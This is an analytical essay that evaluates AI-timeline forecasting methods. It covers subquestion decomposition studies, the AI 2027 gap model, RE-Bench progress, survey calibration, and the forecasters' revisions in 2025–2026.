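Language models allow larger experiments because they can answer hundreds of questions in two ways. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment at FutureSearch, the company that contributed to the AI 2027 forecast. The researchers' system wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, such as whether the US drug regulator would approve a particular eye treatment by the end of the year.

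Like Yuan and colleagues, they measured accuracy by the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who always said 29% would have scored about 0.21.

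Bosse and colleagues tested whether subquestions improve forecasts on 500 randomly chosen questions. In the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5 searched the web, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the results and gave a probability. In the other version, an AI agent also wrote three to five subquestions for each question. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini also read that research and those forecasts before answering the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them.

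The evidence for the improvement is weaker than Bosse and colleagues suggest by calling it significant. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of even a one-sided 95% threshold. That version also used more research, done two days later. A fairer baseline would have done the same amount of extra searching on the same day without subquestions. For comparison, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the final forecaster improved the score on the full set by more, from 0.149 to 0.134.

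The improvement came from better calibration. Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration error, which is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and refinement, which is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Subquestions reduced the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, so the forecaster got no better at telling which events would happen.

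Recalibrating the models' probabilities is simpler than adding subquestions and might have improved accuracy as much. On the full set, the models gave average probabilities of 37% to 42% for events that happened 29% of the time. Removing all of the baseline's calibration error would have lowered its score to about 0.115, which is better than the score with subquestions. Nobody could have removed all of that error in advance, but a partial correction based on earlier questions would be worth testing against subquestions.

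Gemini also didn't have to use a formula to combine the forecasts for the subquestions. It took them as input and produced its own forecast, so the experiment resembles unpacking more than adding up the durations of steps.

Subquestions can help only if their answers matter to the forecast. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict their cruxes, which are subquestions on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They compared these predictions with the cruxes found in the finished forecasts for 59 college basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

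For one game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts actually differed on how many times one team had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier match. To measure the overlap, Reber and colleagues pooled the predicted and actual cruxes and grouped those that were about the same question. In the basketball games, only 13% of groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39% when the researchers shuffled those labels at random. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 40% and 71%.

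Reber and colleagues describe this as worse than a random shuffle. The shuffle shows how much overlap to expect if the predicted and actual cruxes came from the same source, so the result means that the two sets are clearly different. It doesn't mean that a model would do better by naming cruxes at random. Their definition of a crux also excludes anything that all the forecasts agree on, however important. An airline's cash reserves may largely determine whether it goes bankrupt, but they aren't a crux if every forecast assumes the same level.

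The study suggests that a plausible list of subquestions made in advance may miss the ones that most affect the forecast, but it doesn't test whether naming better subquestions would improve accuracy. Reber and colleagues mention a separate benchmark, CruxBench, that comes closer to testing usefulness by measuring how far the answer to a model's chosen question moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that chose the time at random.

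Both experiments concern the probabilities of near-term events. Neither required a model to estimate and add durations, so they cannot show whether a sum of seven gaps predicts an AI milestone better than a direct guess.

### When dividing an AI milestone should help

Decomposition should help most when people have little idea of the whole quantity. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend considering it for uncertain quantities of seven digits or more. AI milestones are uncertain, but they don't fit this rule when the wait is measured in years. Five years is a small, familiar number, though it is also about 2.6 million minutes, and MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge that the choice of unit is a problem for their rule. Forecasters can picture five years, but they don't know how fast AI will improve, and using smaller units doesn't help with that.

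The parts must also be easier to estimate than the whole, and the AI 2027 forecast does poorly on this criterion. For five of Lifland's seven gaps, the upper end of his 80% interval is at least 30 times the lower end. His overall forecast ran from 2026 to after 2050, so its upper end is at least 15 times as far from April 2025 as its lower end. Because the forecast gives no latest date, the whole may still be harder to estimate than the parts, but the published intervals don't show that it is.

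Errors in the parts can cancel only if they are at least partly independent. If the gaps are as strongly correlated as Lifland and Jurkovic assume, much of the error would remain in the total.

The list of subtasks has to be complete, or include enough time for what is missing. Jørgensen thinks that even software teams who know how to build a system easily forget activities and underestimate unexpected events. Lifland and Jurkovic's "other gaps" item serves the same purpose as a team's allowance for surprises, but it isn't based on a record of past overruns.

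Finally, dividing is more attractive when there is no similar project to compare with, because the main alternative is then weak. This is clearly true of a superhuman coder, and Jørgensen would advise adding up the parts. But his teams had years of experience building screens, reports and databases, even when they had never seen a similar project. Nobody has comparable experience of the later gaps on the way to a superhuman coder, so his results only weakly support dividing them.

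## How the AI forecasts have fared since 2025

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of AI 2027's dates for the superhuman coder, because every forecaster's median is still in the future. Some parts of the forecast can already be checked. In the eighteen months since Lifland and Jurkovic published their forecast, other researchers have reported scores on the benchmark their model starts from, and the forecasters have revised the model several times.

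### RE-Bench

One input to the benchmarks-and-gaps model is the date when AI first scores 1.5 on RE-Bench. Lifland and FutureSearch's 80% interval for that date ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, up from 0.61 a year earlier. That increase was a little under 60% of what was needed to reach 1.5. Gemini's score covers only five of the seven tasks, and the best score might have been higher if anyone had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

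The forecasters' own S-shaped curve gives a rough idea of how much longer the rest should take. If scores level off at 2.0, as they assumed, this quantity rises by the same amount every month:

ln(score / (2.0 − score))

With a ceiling of 2, the log-odds of the score (the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from the ceiling) rose from −0.82 to 0.26 in 2025, as the score went from 0.61 to 1.13. A score of 1.5 corresponds to 1.10, and the remaining 0.84 would take about nine months at the same pace. That points to autumn 2026, just inside Jurkovic's interval and a few months before Lifland's median. With a ceiling of 1.67, the forecasters' average estimate of the highest possible score, it would take about 13 months, until early 2027. Both estimates rest on only two scores. Both dates fall well within Lifland's interval, but the second is a few months after Jurkovic's ends.

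A published score can't show whether the forecast came true unless the cost of the AI's work is known, because Lifland and Jurkovic's rule limits the AI to the computing power that a person's wages for equally good work would buy. Epoch AI's figure also stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't show whether a newer model has since passed 1.5 within that limit.

### Other forecasts for the end of 2025

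The RE-Bench figure comes from Epoch AI's review of an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, collaborated on the review. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

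| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
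| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The other three benchmark medians missed by 7 to 20 percentage points, one too high and two too low. On average, 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, very close to the 80% respondents aimed for. But fewer than half of the respondents gave an interval, and five outcomes are too few to show that AI forecasters are well calibrated.

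The forecasts did much worse on revenue. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to extraordinary growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, but an outdated starting figure seems to have mattered about as much. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was around $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as high. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of 4.75, or 1.4 times as much. Multiplied together, these two errors made the forecast too low by almost half.

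One year is also a short time to look ahead. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. That did not happen, but a 10% forecast already implied it probably wouldn't, so this is almost no evidence about whether the survey's median of 2061 was sensible. The earliest dates forecast for whole jobs are only now arriving. Respondents' medians for truck drivers range from about 2026 for those who studied in Asia to 2029 for those who studied in Europe.

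### Gaps that nobody can check yet

In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic had no benchmark for any of the seven gaps, because they expected AI to have saturated every relevant benchmark by the time it reached the gaps. They thought it plausible that someone would build harder benchmarks, but most of the gaps still seem to lack one.

The time-horizon gap is the closest to being measurable. Its milestone is month-long software projects, with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same kind of task. AI could therefore be far past the milestone at 50% reliability and far short of it at 90%, so the 80% horizon would have to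 be measured directly. Test designers find this harder as tasks get longer, because they have to pay people to do the same tasks for comparison.

A RE-Bench score of 1.5 would be weak evidence of how long the next three gaps will take, because they require harder work of a different kind. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give clean feedback and rarely involve several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. To close those gaps, AI has to master large codebases, missing feedback and parallel projects.

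Testing the specialisation gap would require access to AI companies' private projects. Outsiders can track prices and speeds for the cost-and-speed gap, but its milestone also requires every ability from the earlier gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic defined the end of "other gaps" as the arrival of the superhuman coder, so nobody can measure that gap until the event the whole forecast predicts has happened.

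The forecasters didn't expect AI to have crossed many gaps by now. Lifland's median date for RE-Bench saturation is around the start of 2027, so in his median case AI has not yet begun to cross the first gap. Jurkovic's median date was around January 2026, but he expected the time-horizon gap alone to require another 16 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

### The revisions of 2025

In May 2025, about a month after publication, Lifland moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. Modelling diminishing returns to research added 8 months. New assumptions about growth in the research workforce added 4 months, and new assumptions about computing power added 2. Allowing for uncertainty in two other settings added 3, while two other changes moved the date 4 months earlier. These effects add up to 13 months rather than 15 because he estimated each from a separate batch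 of simulations that was accurate only to within a month or two.

He kept his original estimates for the six gaps after the time-horizon gap. Most of the 15-month change came from revising his estimate of how fast AI would get through the steps. The most likely year hardly changed, going from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028. The upper end of the 80% interval was 2095.

In December 2025, the group replaced its forecasting model and put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than before. The AI Futures Project wrote that improvements to the modelling had changed its members' views more than new evidence had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a breakdown of the 5-year figure, using Lifland's median settings:

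| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI help before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay, about an eighth, came from AI's 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings predicted. Most of the rest came from changes to how the forecasters calculated the date, including correcting the interpolation bug. Checking only the original forecast's benchmark predictions would have given little warning that the forecasters were about to add years to the date.

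The new model gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder, about 3 years later than Lifland's first benchmarks-and-gaps median and less than 2 years later than his revised one. The forecasters instead compared it with their simpler time-horizon model, which at its fastest gave January 2027 with median settings, so the 5-year difference does not mean that the sum of gaps was 5 years too short.

Some newspapers made the revision look even larger. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others compared the old model's most likely year with a date that the new model gave for median settings. In a skewed forecast, these dates can be years apart even if the forecaster's views have not changed. Lifland's first benchmarks-and-gaps forecast had 2027 as its most likely year and December 2028 as its median.

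### Shorter forecasts in 2026

In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates forward again. The table shows the overall medians of Lifland and of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027.

| When | Milestone | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2028 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | early 2032 | late 2029 |
| After the April 2026 update | Automated coder | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |

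New evidence played a larger part this time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites results from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and a new version of METR's tests. Partly because of this evidence, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At 4 months each, that brings the milestone forward by about 6 months, a third of his total revision of roughly 18 months. The shift is smaller if later doublings are faster. Although a new model prompted the change, the required time horizon is still a guess.

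Both forecasters ended up close to their dates from a year earlier, but for an easier milestone, the automated coder. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Automated coders don't have to be as fast or as numerous as superhuman coders. In the gap model, Lifland allowed 6.9 months of progress for the cost-and-speed gap alone. Comparing the dates in the table without adjusting for the change in definition therefore makes the forecasters look more consistent than they were.

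In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast timelines had shortened slightly again. It also said it was somewhat more confident in them because it had better evidence and models.

### From a list of gaps to a trend

The later models don't add up gaps, so difficulties such as poor feedback and huge codebases no longer have their own durations. In the December 2025 model, the forecasters extend the trend in time horizons and choose the horizon at which they think AI could do all of a company's coding. A forecaster who thinks those difficulties matter has to choose a longer horizon. The model then estimates how much better AI must get to reach the chosen horizon, taking into account chips, staff and the help AI gives its own developers.

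This avoids counting the same learning twice, but it relies heavily on a number that is hard to interpret. In the December post, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AI would need one of 100 years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model. One of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note's alternative model has 8 parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

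In August, the forecasters added two other ways to set the finish line. One is AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI help. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

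T = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives spring 2028. But the result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound. With 1.04 as the starting value, the same formula gives about 44 months, or spring 2030.

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. Because he chose the parameters before calculating the dates, the agreement is better evidence than if he had adjusted them to match. However, the methods share a model of how quickly AI will improve, and he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured parameters that fitted their existing views. A stronger test would have three separate groups each use one method without knowing the others' dates.

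### Grading the pace of AI 2027

The forecasters also compared the AI 2027 scenario itself with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. By August 2026, they had raised their estimate to roughly 70–90%.

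The single figure combines very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. The overall pace also depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gives 58–66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters prefer to average by category because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. That is a fair reason, but the choice changes the result by nearly as much as the early and later grades differ.

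One low grade reflects a correction to the starting estimate. AI 2027 came out before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. After the trial, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so comparing the two showed almost no progress.

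The forecasters' grade for time horizons depends heavily on which prediction they compare the same measurements with. METR's 80% horizon grew at 66% of the pace in the forecasters' original published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation where the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

Even if AI progress had exactly matched the scenario's pace, that would not validate the sum of gaps, because the scenario's dates didn't come from that method. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's gap model put the arrival of the superhuman coder almost two years later than the scenario did, and FutureSearch's put it about five years later.

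The graded predictions also have little to do with the gaps. They include revenue, company valuations, computing power and benchmark scores, but not whether AI can work without feedback or manage several projects. Jurkovic's median gaps add up to 33 months and FutureSearch's to 75, and the grading provides almost no evidence about which list is closer to the truth.

### What accurate parts can show about a total

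The AI Digest survey shows that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when machines will outperform people at every task. Respondents who expected this milestone by 2030 forecast the research benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39). Epoch AI explains that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect the milestone late if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of what remains. Accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle whether they are a poor measure, which is a central disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that the milestone is decades away.

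A 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra had several accurate inputs but a poor overall result. She estimated when developers could afford the computing power that, by her estimate, training a human-level AI would require. Her median for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient every year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second, so this input was wrong by a factor of 65. Cotra is good at forecasting components and finished third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She had also named algorithms as the input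 she was least sure of.

Lifland's model is less exposed to this danger because it adds most of its parts, though one bad estimate of a long gap can still dominate the total. If RE-Bench saturates exactly when he expected, that removes the uncertainty about the starting date, but the 80% interval for the six gaps after the time-horizon gap still runs from roughly 17 to nearly 130 months of progress, even if the gaps are independent. Getting the first date right would show that he can predict a benchmark score, not how long AI takes to learn to work without feedback.

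The first gap that someone can time should be much more informative, because the forecasters assume that the gaps tend to be short or long together. Suppose AI crosses the engineering-complexity gap in about 3 weeks, one standard deviation faster than Lifland's median of 3 months. Given the model's correlation of 0.7, his median for the feedback-loops gap should fall from 6 months to 2, and his medians for the five remaining gaps should add up to about 8 months instead of 21.5. This large revision would depend on a single measurement and on a correlation that Lifland and Jurkovic also had to guess.
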